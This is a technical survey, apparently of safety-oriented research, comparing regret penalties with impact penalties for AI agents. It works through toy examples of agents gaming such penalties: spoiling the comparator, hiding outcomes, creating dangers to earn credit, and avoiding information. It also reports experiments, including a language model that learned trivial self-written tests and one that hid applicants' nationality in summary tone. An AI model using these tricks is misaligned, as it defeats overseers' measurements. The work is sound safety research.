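Regret penalties and impact penalties based on attainable utility both compare the value of the chosen action with that of another action in the same state, but regret penalties use the best alternative, while impact penalties use doing nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that work on side effects uses the baseline to measure impact, not to judge performance. It also mentions an intermediate proposal by Kosoy, which compares an agent's performance with that of an agent that always delegates to a human.

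The two-door example shows how the difference affects behaviour. Suppose the agent may also stay outside and receive nothing, and that the doors lock behind it. For relative reachability, count five situations: being outside, in the narrow room, or in the wide room, and having opened the left or the right box. The agent can reach all five from outside, three from the wide room, and only its current one from the narrow room or after opening a box. Under the undiscounted stepwise version, it loses access to four fifths of the situations by either route. Through the narrow door it loses them all at once, and through the wide door it loses some on entering and the rest on opening a box.

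| Plan | Hindsight regret, counted only in the room | Ex-ante regret at every step | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay outside | 0 | −8λ | 0 |
| Narrow door | 5 | 5 − 3λ | 5 − 0.8λ |
| Wide door | 8 − 2λ | 8 | 8 − 0.8λ |

As before, with a hindsight regret penalty the agent prefers the narrow door once λ exceeds 1.5, and with an ex-ante regret penalty it always prefers the wide one. With relative reachability, the agent takes the wide door until λ exceeds 10 and then stays outside. A regret penalty that covers the first choice removes the reward for inaction, because staying outside falls short of the best option by 8. But the comparator then depends on the option set, so the agent may have a reason to shrink it.

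Adding a reachability penalty, which penalizes lost options, would not correct the regret penalty in this example. The agent loses the same four fifths of its options whichever door it takes, so the added penalty would be equal and the agent would still prefer the narrow door. A reachability penalty discourages shrinking the option set only if the lost options would otherwise have survived.

The choice of baseline can determine whether the robot breaks its fine tool to avoid regret about delicate work. With λ at 6, working for 100 days scores 300 and breaking the tool scores 400. Suppose the designer adds a reachability penalty with weight μ. Breaking the tool puts half of all states out of reach, and ordinary work puts none out of reach. Under the initial inaction baseline, breaking the tool incurs a penalty of 0.5μ on each of the 100 days, so the robot keeps the tool if μ exceeds 2. Under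 the stepwise baseline, the penalty applies only once, so μ has to exceed 200. The stepwise baseline is the best at preventing offsetting, but it gives the weakest protection against permanent losses unless the designer adjusts the weight for the length of the task.

An attainable utility penalty would also protect the tool, but it discourages learning because it penalizes gains. Suppose the agent in the two-box room can learn to read the labels before it chooses, which raises the value of the room from 8 to 10. If the contents of the boxes are the only auxiliary reward and the penalty is unscaled, learning incurs a penalty of 2λ. The agent scores 10 − 2λ if it learns and 8 if it doesn't, so it won't learn if λ exceeds 1. An ex-ante regret penalty at every step encourages learning, because refusing to learn would leave the agent 2 short of the value it could attain.

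The two kinds of penalty also need different knowledge. For its baseline, an impact penalty needs a prediction of what would happen if the agent did nothing, which a designer can sometimes check by leaving the agent idle. A regret penalty needs the value of every alternative that might have been best. However, an impact penalty also needs reachabilities or auxiliary values for the states it compares. Krakovna and colleagues say that computing exact relative reachability between all pairs of states is not feasible beyond gridworlds. Turner and colleagues expect attainable utility to scale better because it needs only one learned value function for each auxiliary goal.

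### Side effects in recent work

The stepwise baseline is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), which trains agents to consider others by imagining the consequences of their actions, uses it for the reasons Turner and colleagues gave. The paper's penalty is meant to apply only to negative effects.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, extend the idea to language-model agents. They note that the original requires optimal values for every auxiliary goal, gives no principled way to choose λ, and offers no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. Their method keeps the comparison with a cautious default action but replaces the auxiliary values with scores from a group of overseers and adjusts λ in response to observed failures. In tests on coding tasks and text games, violation rates came close to their targets.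 The method addresses the choice of λ but still relies on a default that is safe enough to fall back on.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the risks of an agent's actions, also uses a default action. It counts an action as having a side effect if, compared with doing nothing, the action changes what happens to designated external systems, such as ledgers or databases, and the agent can't freely and immediately reverse the change. Naming the systems in advance makes the definition less general than Krakovna and colleagues wanted, but the evaluator no longer has to estimate what the agent could achieve from every state, an estimate that the self-restricting robot exploited.

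Other current safeguards rely on rules about particular tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes one system that blocks calls that are hard to reverse, and a widely used protocol that lets providers mark their tools as read-only or destructive. These marks are advisory.

AI agents still cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorized side effects in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs in which the agent achieved the goal. Ambiguous instructions made them more likely, but they still occurred in 8.4% of runs on tasks with traps but no ambiguity. The benchmark scores each change by whether the user had authorized it, so an agent can't improve its result by restricting its own abilities or by making the damage the default outcome.

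## Offsetting a regret penalty

An agent under an impact penalty offsets by moving the world toward the baseline, for example by putting a vase it rescued back on the conveyor belt. A regret penalty depends on the gap between an outcome and its comparator, so after a bad choice the agent can reduce the penalty by changing either one. If the evaluator compares only totals, the agent can cancel a loss in one place with a gain in another. It can also lower the comparator by spoiling the option it gave up. If doing better than some default earns a bonus, the agent can collect that bonus by creating a danger and then averting it.

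### Compensation

Suppose an agent hands out boxes to two people, Ann and Ben. A default rule would have given Ann 10 and Ben 6, but the agent gives Ann 6 and Ben 10. Both totals are 16, so an evaluator that compares totals finds no shortfall. An evaluator that compares each person's outcome separately, and counts any gain over the default as zero, finds that Ann is 4 short.

If $x_i$ is the amount by which person $i$ falls short of the comparator, with a minus sign for a gain, then

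$$\max\Big(\sum_i x_i,\,0\Big) \;\le\; \sum_i \max(x_i,\,0)$$

The two sides differ only when some people lose and others gain. One person's gain can therefore offset another's loss only if the evaluator adds up the shortfalls before removing negative values, and if the agent can beat the comparator for at least one person. If the comparator for each person is the best box that person could have had, nobody can do better, and no gain can cancel Ann's loss.

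Comparing totals also affects what the agent does next. Suppose it has given both people 6 and can pay to raise Ben's outcome to 10. This adds 4 to the reward and removes a penalty of 4λ, so the agent would pay up to 4(1+λ) for a gain of 4. If the evaluator subtracts the payment from the agent's total, the agent pays at most 4. Comparing each person's outcome separately also limits the payment to 4, because Ann's loss is still penalized whatever happens to Ben.

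Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual Harm*, keep losses and gains apart in this way. Their measure compares the utility $U$ that a person actually received with the utility $U_0$ that the same person would have received, in the same circumstances, if the agent had taken a default action:

$$\text{harm} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,U_0-U)\big] \qquad \text{benefit} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,U-U_0)\big]$$

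Benefit minus harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any increase in harm that comes with an equal increase in benefit. Richens, Beard and Thompson instead have the agent maximize utility minus λ times harm, so it accepts a unit of harm only if it brings at least 1+λ units of benefit.

The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but according to the paper, doctors prefer Treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would have survived untreated. Treatment 1 therefore has a harm of 0, while Treatment 2 has a harm of 0.1 if its fatal reaction is equally likely in patients who would and would not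 have recovered on their own. With λ at 1, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.7.

The paper also proves a theorem about agents whose objective depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, not on what would have happened otherwise. If people's preferences depend enough on outcomes, then for any such objective, some change in the environment will make it favour, or at least permit, a needlessly harmful action. This holds even if the agent retrains after the change.

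In a second world with the same recovery rates, Treatment 1 could kill some patients who would have recovered untreated, while the only patients who die under Treatment 2 would have died anyway. An objective that depends only on outcomes gives each treatment the same score in both worlds, so it can't rank the less harmful treatment higher in both. Basing the reward on human ratings doesn't avoid this problem if the reward still depends only on actions and outcomes.

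The theorem doesn't show that such a change is likely, but it does expose a problem with the harm penalty, which avoids the mistake only if the evaluator's causal model identifies the right world. Richens, Beard and Thompson acknowledge this limitation and suggest using an upper bound on harm when the model is unknown. That bound is 0.2 for both treatments, so it can't reproduce the doctors' preference.

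They also applied the penalty to a dosing model for the drug aripiprazole, fitted to clinical trial results. A lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the expected improvement. The calculation depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses, which the trials could not measure directly.

### A rival definition of harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if they end up below that level and the action, rather than some alternative, caused the worse outcome. In a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the amount of harm is

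$$\max_{a'}\;\max\big(0,\;\min(d,\,u')-u\big)$$

Here $d$ is the default utility, $u$ is the actual utility, and $u'$ is the utility of the contrasting outcome for the alternative action $a'$. If several contrasting outcomes qualify, the largest amount counts.

The word "caused" has a technical meaning. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so comparing outcomes with and without Alice's theft shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues allow an evaluator to hold some facts fixed when making this comparison. If the evaluator holds fixed that Eve did not steal the clubs, Bob would have kept them without Alice's theft, so Alice caused the loss. Richens, Beard and Thompson reach the same conclusion by leaving out the effect of Alice's theft on Eve.

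The two definitions give different figures for the treatments. The table adds hindsight regret, counted as 1 for a patient who dies when another option would have saved them. It assumes that natural recovery, resistance to Treatment 1 and fatal reactions to Treatment 2 are independent:

| Measure | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Harm relative to no treatment | 0% | 0% | 10% |
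| Harm according to Beckers and colleagues | 46% | 16% | 20% |
| Hindsight regret | 46% | 16% | 16% |

Beckers and colleagues give figures of 16% and 20%, taking a cure as the default utility. Treatment 1's 16% are patients who die but would have been cured by Treatment 2. Treatment 2's 20% is made up of a different 16%, whom Treatment 1 or no treatment would have saved, and 4% who would have died anyway but whom Treatment 2 killed first. Hindsight regret leaves out the 4%, so it is the same for both treatments. As in Sarver's model, options with equal average outcomes have equal average regret. A designer who shares the doctors' preference would need to penalize something other than proportional regret.

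Beckers and colleagues object to using no treatment as the default because an agent that treated nobody would then harm nobody, and would rank above one that used Treatment 2. That ranking follows if the agent only minimizes harm. If it maximizes utility minus λ times harm, leaving everyone untreated scores 0.5 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent withholds treatment only when λ exceeds 3. The default is still exempt from the penalty, just as buying nothing was in the jam shop example.

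In reply, Richens, Beard and Thompson argue that medicine usually measures harm against a placebo, not against the best possible treatment for each patient. They also describe a drowning soldier whose officer decides not to attempt a rescue. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer tries, and another will fire if he doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. The rival definition still finds that the officer harmed the soldier if an evaluator holds fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, because a rescue would then have succeeded. The objection is persuasive for a penalty on avoidable losses, because nothing the officer could have done would have saved the soldier.

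Both definitions require someone to specify which actions were possible. Beckers and colleagues consider a self-driving car that swerves into a fence, injuring its driver, to avoid hitting a stationary car, which would have injured him more. If those were the only two possible actions, the car prevented a worse outcome. If it could also have alerted the driver in time for him to avoid both, the swerve harmed him even under their stricter definition, which doesn't count an injury as harm when the alternative would have been worse. An agent that could remove the alert from the list of possible actions would reduce the harm attributed to it without driving any better.

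### Lowering the comparator

Suppose an agent has opened the box with 6 when the other held 10. The evaluator will open the other box later, but the agent can first pay 1 to replace its contents with 4. If the agent leaves the other box alone, its regret is 4 and its score is 6 − 4λ. If it replaces the contents, it keeps 5 after paying, and the evaluator finds only 4, which is less than the 6 the agent took. The agent's regret is then 0 and its score is 5, so replacing the contents gives a higher score when λ exceeds 0.25.

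More generally, spoiling an option is worthwhile if λ times the reduction in measured regret exceeds the reward the agent gives up to do it. In this example, the reduction is 4 because the evaluator counts negative regret as zero. If it kept negative regret, the spoiled box would give a regret of −2, the reduction would be 6, and the threshold for λ would fall to 1/6.

Measuring regret with a true counterfactual removes this gain. The evaluator works out what would have happened if the agent had opened the other box at the moment of choice. That box still held 10 then, so the regret is 4 even if the agent spoils it afterwards. Spoiling therefore scores 5 − 4λ, which is always 1 less than leaving the box alone.

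The rollback has to undo the agent's later actions as well as the original choice. Suppose the forgone box contains a seedling that will grow to be worth 10, but only 4 if the agent cuts off its water. If the evaluator restores the seedling but replays the agent's later actions, the agent cuts off the water again and the comparator is still 4. External regret has the same flaw because it keeps the history that the agent's actions produced. The evaluator therefore needs a rule for what the agent would have done after making the other choice.

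*Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024), which trains vehicles with a constraint on harm, uses a fixed default policy for this purpose. For each state the vehicle visited, the method infers the random disturbances from the record, restarts a simulation from that state under the same disturbances, and lets the default policy drive. In the experiments, the simulator supplied the disturbances, so the method did not have to infer them.

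Outside a simulator, the rollback depends on evidence about the moment of choice. If nobody recorded the contents of the boxes, the evaluator might find the 4 and assume it had always been there. Suppose the evaluator detects spoiling with probability *q* and otherwise assumes the contents are unchanged. Spoiling is then worthwhile if 4λ(1 − *q*) exceeds 1. Detecting 90% of spoiling raises the threshold for λ from 0.25 to 2.5, but a large enough penalty still makes spoiling worthwhile. A record made before the choice that the agent can't alter removes the incentive at any λ, though the causal model still has to be right about what would have happened next.

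An agent can also lower the default against which harm is measured. In one of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery would probably restore the patient to 1. If the patient expects full health, the medication causes a harm of 0.5. If the patient has become used to the medication, they consider 0.5 a reasonable default, and the harm is 0. An agent penalized for this harm could therefore lower its penalty by prescribing the medication until the patient expected nothing better.

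Replacing the default after each decision can also lead an agent to an option that is worse for most people than the original default. Sawant and Stensrud's *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a critique with the same main title, gives a hypothetical example with three options for tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. But at least two thirds would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. An agent that started with no treatment and compared each new option only with the previous one could switch to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and leave most patients worse off than if they had not been treated.

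Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utilities. All three options average 3.5 on their six-point scale, so neither change counts as harmful and the cycle disappears. But in this comparison, patients cured by strong antibiotics offset those who develop a highly resistant infection.

### Creating a danger and averting it

Some designers may want to reward an agent for preventing harm. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) describes losses that can favour treating a patient whom the treatment saves over treating one who would have survived anyway. An agent that earned a bonus for each patient it saved could gain by letting healthy people become ill enough to need saving.

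The same incentive arises when an evaluator gives credit for doing better than inaction. Suppose a pot stands safely on a shelf, and the task reward doesn't depend on it. The robot can push the pot to the edge for free. The pot will then fall on the next step and cause a loss of 10, unless the robot spends 1 to put it back. At each step, the evaluator compares the robot's action with doing nothing. It subtracts λ from the robot's reward for each unit of loss and, if it gives credit, adds λ for each unit of improvement.

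If the evaluator considers only immediate effects, pushing the pot incurs no penalty because nothing has fallen yet. On the next step, doing nothing would cause a loss of 10, so putting the pot back earns 10λ. The robot gains once λ exceeds 0.1 and can repeat the trick indefinitely. If the evaluator also predicts the future effects of each action, the push incurs a penalty of 10λ, which cancels the later credit. Leaving the pot alone scores 0 in every case:

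| What the evaluator counts | Push the pot and put it back | Push the pot and let it fall |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate effects, with credit | 10λ − 1 | 0 |
| Predicted effects, with credit | −1 | −10λ |
| Immediate effects, without credit | −1 | 0 |
| Predicted effects, without credit | −1 − 10λ | −10λ |

Removing credit stops the robot from creating dangers to get it, but if only immediate effects count, the robot can still let the pot fall without a penalty. Richens, Beard and Thompson suggest a version of counterfactual harm for reinforcement learning that would have the same problem if the reward recorded the loss only when the pot fell. Their version compares the reward of each step with the reward the default action would have produced from the same state, and by the second step the pot is already on the edge. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* also measures harm step by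 step from the current state.

With predicted effects but no credit, the robot has no reason to push the pot. If it does push the pot, the penalty gives it no reason to put the pot back, because doing so lowers its score by 1 and avoids no penalty. The agent in the door example had no reason to close the door for the same reason.

Penalizing predicted effects and giving credit for removing them avoids both problems in this example. The robot gains nothing by creating the danger, and once it has done so, putting the pot back saves 10λ. However, the evaluator has to predict the danger equally well when it sets the penalty and when it sets the credit. If it gives the pot only an even chance of falling after the push, but is certain one step later that it will fall, the penalty is 5λ and the credit is 10λ, so the robot profits once λ exceeds 0.2. The robot then has an incentive to look for dangers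 that the evaluator underestimates until they are about to cause damage.

Vaskov and colleagues avoid this by comparing what happens in the rest of the episode with what would have happened under the default policy. If the robot puts the pot back, nothing falls and there is no harm, so it loses only the 1 it spent. If the pot falls, comparing from before the push gives a harm of 10. The robot therefore has a reason to prevent the fall but gets no credit for doing better than the default.

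Vaskov and colleagues' constraint uses the largest harm found at any point in the episode, so later good conduct can't cancel it. But after one serious harm, lesser harms don't increase the maximum. They note that a designer could use a sum instead. They report that the method produced safer policies than existing constrained methods for a simulated rover on roads with uncertain friction and for parking a tractor with a trailer.

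Correct ex-ante regret gives no credit either, because no action can do better than the best one available. If the reward includes the pot's safety, pushing the pot has a regret of 1, because the robot must then give up at least 1 unit of reward to put it back. Putting it back then has a regret of 0, and letting it fall has a regret of 9. The penalty therefore discourages the robot from creating danger and encourages it to avert danger. But this works only if the reward includes the pot's safety, and impact penalties are needed because rewards leave such things out.

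### Repair and concealment

A designer wants some kinds of offsetting. An agent that opened the box with 6 might be able to exchange it for the 10 by giving up *r* in reward. This also reduces the regret to 0, and the agent ends up with 10 − *r*, compared with 5 if it spoils the other box. It therefore prefers repair whenever *r* is below 5, which includes every case where *r* is less than the 4 gained from the exchange. Repair and spoiling reduce the penalty equally, so the preference for repair comes from the ordinary reward, which increases only with repair.

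If the loss falls on someone the reward leaves out, that difference disappears. Repair then improves the agent's score by 4λ − *r* and spoiling improves it by 4λ − 1, so the agent prefers repair if *r* is less than 1 and spoiling if *r* is greater than 1. Rolling back to the moment of choice restores the difference. Spoiling then no longer lowers the comparator, but repair still raises the actual outcome.

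A rollback doesn't help if the agent hides the actual outcome. An agent that makes an outcome worth 6 look like it is worth 10 reduces measured regret as much as one that supplies the missing 4. The assistant that suppressed error messages exploited the same weakness. To tell repair from concealment, the evaluator needs evidence that the agent can't control, such as someone else's inspection of the outcome.

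Even with perfect evidence, the designer has to decide which later events count as repair. In an example by Richens, Beard and Thompson, Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve takes pity on him and replaces it. If the default utility is what Bob had at the start, then under the definition of Beckers and colleagues he has not been harmed, because he has as much as before. Richens, Beard and Thompson leave Eve's response out of the comparison and count the full amount as harm caused by Alice, on the grounds that someone else's kindness should not cancel a theft.

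If the evaluator also left out Alice's own repayments, she would have no incentive to return the money. A designer could count the agent's own repairs and exclude help from others, but would have to specify how to distinguish the two. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing which effects to include gives the modeler too much freedom to get the result they want.

Richens, Beard and Thompson accept that the choice depends on the case. They compare a thief who takes $1 from Bob, and thereby stops another thief from taking $2, with someone who shoots a captive to spare him from being tortured to death. In their view, the thief harmed Bob, but the shooter did not harm the captive in the morally relevant sense. Both cases have the same causal model with different labels, so an evaluator that used only the model and the utilities would have to treat them alike.

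## What trained agents have been shown to do

The calculations so far show which policy would score highest, but training may never find that policy. No published experiment appears to have trained a regret-penalized agent and then tested whether it shrinks its options, avoids information, keeps a model vague, or offsets its penalty. The closest evidence comes from agents that could influence some other part of their training signal, such as the impact-penalized agents in the sushi and vase worlds.

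*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides terms for this gap. An incentive is *present* if a behaviour would improve the agent's performance, *revealed* if the agent would learn the behaviour more often than chance given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the agent behaves that way. A derivation can only show that an incentive is present.

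### What a learner has to discover

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try a trick by chance before it can learn that the trick increases its reward. Suppose an agent usually takes the action it rates highest, but one time in ten it picks at random from four actions. It will try each of the other three actions about once in 40 steps. If lowering the penalty takes two such actions in a row, the agent will complete the sequence about once in 1,600 attempts, or once in 64,000 if it takes three. A language model might need fewer attempts, because its training data may already cover what a lock does.

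The agent also has to connect the trick with its later benefit. Suppose locking a box reduces reward by 1 now and avoids a penalty of 6 three steps later. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, avoiding the penalty is worth about 4.4 now, so the agent gains by locking the box. With γ at 0.5, it is worth only 0.75, so the agent does better not to lock it. Neither exploration nor foresight matters if the agent cannot affect the comparator.

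### Agents that choose what to learn about their reward

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximize it. In the paper's example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. A banker's rewards are easier to earn. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can pick its own reward function by choosing which parent to ask.

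They call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that asking merely reveals those facts. A process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change the average reward function it expects to end up with. In symbols, the sum

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid h]$$

must be the same for every policy π, from any point in the task onward. Here $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations, and $R$ is the reward function that the process assigns to it. A process that fails this condition is *riggable*.

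Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenced. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that is rewarded for winning and plays white or black depending on a coin toss. Before the toss, the program can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the program is rewarded for a white win, so the average reward function stays the same. But the program gains by reversing the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

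Comparators can also be riggable or uninfluenceable. The record that an agent could lower from 8 to 3 was riggable. The expected hindsight maximum is uninfluenceable, because it estimates a fact about the boxes. A comparator falls in between if the evaluator compares the agent's reward with the contents of a single box, counts negative regret as zero, and lets the agent choose beforehand whether that box will be the one it opens or the other one. The comparator averages 8 either way, but the agent can avoid the penalty by choosing the box it opens, which lowers its average regret from 2 to 0.

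To see what a learner would do, Armstrong and colleagues built a gridworld of 12 squares. Money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step costs 0.1. The standard agent adopts the career named by the first parent it asks, and if it asks neither, its reward is the average of the two careers. The counterfactual agent's career is the one its mother would have named if it had gone straight to her, whatever it actually does. The researchers treat her answer as correct. They trained both agents with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error, and repeated each setup 1,000 times:

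| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own measure | Standard agent, true reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent makes a detour to ask its mother. Her answer never varies, but the banker's reward counts in full only if the agent asks her. The agent would have earned more under either reward function by going straight to the money. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can produce this kind of certain loss if the reward functions are suitably relabelled. When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent takes the money without asking either, so that their answer can't count. When the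 answers vary independently, the agent asks its father because he is closer, even though the mother's answer is the correct one.

Q-learning thus produced both pointless questions and deliberate ignorance without prompting. However, the agent had to learn only 36 situations, and it could ask or avoid a parent within a few steps. The counterfactual agent also had a correct account of what its mother would have said, which an evaluator of regret often lacks.

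### Learners that look only one step ahead

A designer might try to hide such incentives by training the agent on immediate reward alone. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by ½ and raises its next reward by 1. An agent with a discount factor γ of 0 should always defect, while one that looks ahead should cooperate. Cooperation here stands for any investment in a better future, which could include removing an option now to avoid regret later.

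Simple learners trained on immediate reward defected, as intended. Population-based training trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. When it was added, large populations often learned to cooperate, although each learner still trained only on immediate reward. Copying favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. This happened even when learners were copied after every step, probably because learners that cooperate now tend to have cooperated just before.

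Q-learning with γ at 0 sometimes failed even without any population. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Most of its cooperations followed another cooperation and earned a reward of 0, while most of its defections followed another defection and earned −½. The agent's estimates therefore mixed up the effect of an action with the effect of the situation in which it usually took that action.

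Krueger and colleagues reduced the problem by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited the next one to arrive. Cooperation fell to nearly the level seen without population-based training, though it remained as high as 20% in some small populations. Rotation did not work well in their simulated news recommender, where population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests and drove more users away. When the two methods were compared at equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker learners had not found the incentive.

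Designers routinely train an agent several times and keep the version with the best score. If that score includes a regret penalty, the selection could favour agents that shrink their options, even if no single training run gave them an incentive to do so.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested short-sighted training on language models. Their method optimizes each step for its immediate reward plus the approval of an overseer, who judges how useful the action seems for the rest of the task. They prove that this removes the agent's incentive to control later states and rewards, although the agent may still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

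In the experiment closest to a comparator that the agent can influence, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model was rewarded for writing correct tests, regardless of how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, its measured score was lower, but its code did better on held-out tests. Both results held across ten runs. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected what it explored.

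A gridworld experiment varied how far ahead the agent looked. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw a box go in. The agent could score twice by pushing the other box in front of the camera. A fully short-sighted agent did not learn to do this, but agents with longer horizons did. When the overseer's approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

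The source of the approval also matters. In another experiment, a model had to summarize loan applications without revealing the applicants' nationality and then decide on them from the summaries alone. Ordinary training taught it to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, while MONA did not. But the hidden signals returned when approval depended on the decisions a frozen model made from each summary.

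The two doors show how this could happen with regret. Suppose neither door pays anything until the agent opens a box, and the designer penalizes hindsight regret only in the room. A short-sighted agent then has no reason to prefer either door. If the overseer bases its approval on the reward it expects behind each door, the wide door gets 8 and the narrow door gets 5, so the agent takes the wide door. But if the approval is the penalized score from playing the task to the end, the agent again prefers the narrow door once λ exceeds 1.5.

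MONA does not prevent single-step tricks, such as writing code that looks up the expected test results. Short-sighted training would also not protect a comparator that the agent could alter with the same action that earns its reward. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the method may reduce performance, because the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognize.

### When someone else chooses the situations

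A regret-penalized agent can gain by avoiding situations where it does badly. In minimax-regret environment design, an adversary instead looks for the environments where the agent's expected regret is highest, and the agent trains there to maximize its ordinary return, with no penalty for regret.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to goal misgeneralization, where an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes, and the cheese is in the top-left corner 99% of the time. If returns run from 0 to 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, which ordinary training may never correct. The adversary can show it only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where going to the corner loses much more. Abdel Sadek and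 colleagues prove that, if the agent can see which maze it is in, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible has an expected return within ε of the best possible for any mix of the available mazes.

Experiments in three gridworlds varied the share of training mazes in which the right and wrong goals called for different behaviour. Training on randomly drawn mazes taught the wrong goal unless this share reached about 10% in two of the worlds and 1% in the third. The regret-based methods usually taught the right goal at smaller shares. The strongest version, which could edit mazes and used the highest achievable return in each, did so at every nonzero share tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

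A more practical version estimated the highest achievable return in each maze as the best return the agent had achieved there. In a world where the mouse had to collect keys and open chests, it rarely did well by chance in the mazes that mattered, so their estimated regret was too low. The best adversary using this estimate did worse than choosing mazes at random. Similarly, in the two-box room, an agent that had only ever found 6 would have an estimated regret of 0, even though the other box always held 10. The mouse had no incentive to keep its record low because it trained on return alone, but a regret-penalized agent would.

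Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, choose situations within a single game. AlphaZero learns board games by playing against itself, always starting from the opening position. Their version starts half its games from stored positions with high "regret", which here means the program's average squared error about who would win:

$$\mathcal{R}(s_t) = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t}^{T}\big(V(s_i)-z\big)^2$$

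where $V(s_i)$ is the program's evaluation of its chosen move at position $s_i$, $z$ is the final result, and $T$ marks the end of the game. This measures the accuracy of the program's judgment, not how much better another move would have been.

The stored positions include ones that the program considered while planning but never reached in play, so it can't keep a position out of training just by avoiding it on the board. Across Go, Othello and Hex on small boards, the method beat AlphaZero by an average of 77 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, and beat a method that restarts from randomly chosen past positions by 89. Further training with the method also raised a strong Go program's win rate against KataGo, a leading open-source program, from 69.3% to 78.2%. The other two methods produced no meaningful improvement.

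The average regret of stored Go positions fell from 0.655 when they entered the store to 0.296 when they left, so the program improved in the positions it had misjudged. A regret penalty might have taught it to avoid those positions instead, but these results don't show that, because the program was trained to predict and win games, not to minimize its regret.

### Other training methods that use regret

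Other current methods also use regret without giving the agent much control over the comparator. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) describes fine-tuning a language model with rewards based on the regrets that a previously trained poker solver assigns to each action. The model's bets influence which decisions it faces next, but the solver also assigns regret to those bets, and to a fold that ends the hand. This is closer to ex-ante regret at every step than to a penalty that starts only after the agent has narrowed its options.

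*TRACER* (2026) uses regret to decide when to call on each of several cooperating language models. It compares the value of each choice with the current policy's value, so the baseline changes as the system learns. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* cites earlier work in which training on regret signals helped models adapt in single-agent environments. *Look Back*, by Kim and colleagues, reports that agents learn better with a model built for hindsight comparisons than with an ordinary world model when the environment is harder to predict than the effects of the agent's actions.

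These methods use regret to improve decisions. They don't test whether an agent would avoid decisions that expose it to regret.

### A test with two doors

Researchers could test this directly with a small version of the two-door example. Neither door would give a reward on entry, to rule out impatience as an explanation. The narrow door would lead to one box holding a reward of 5, and the wide door to the usual two boxes, shuffled each time. Before choosing a door, the agent could give up 1 unit of reward to pull a lever.

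The lever's effect would vary. In one condition, an inspector opens the unchosen box unless the agent has pulled the lever, and the evaluator counts only opened boxes. In another, the evaluator never sees inside the boxes and uses a causal model that names the better box with 90% accuracy, which the lever lowers to 60%. In the remaining conditions, the lever does nothing. With λ at 3, and with the evaluator comparing only the contents of the boxes, the expected scores are:

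| What the evaluator penalizes | Narrow door | Wide door | Lever, then wide door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 8 | 7 |
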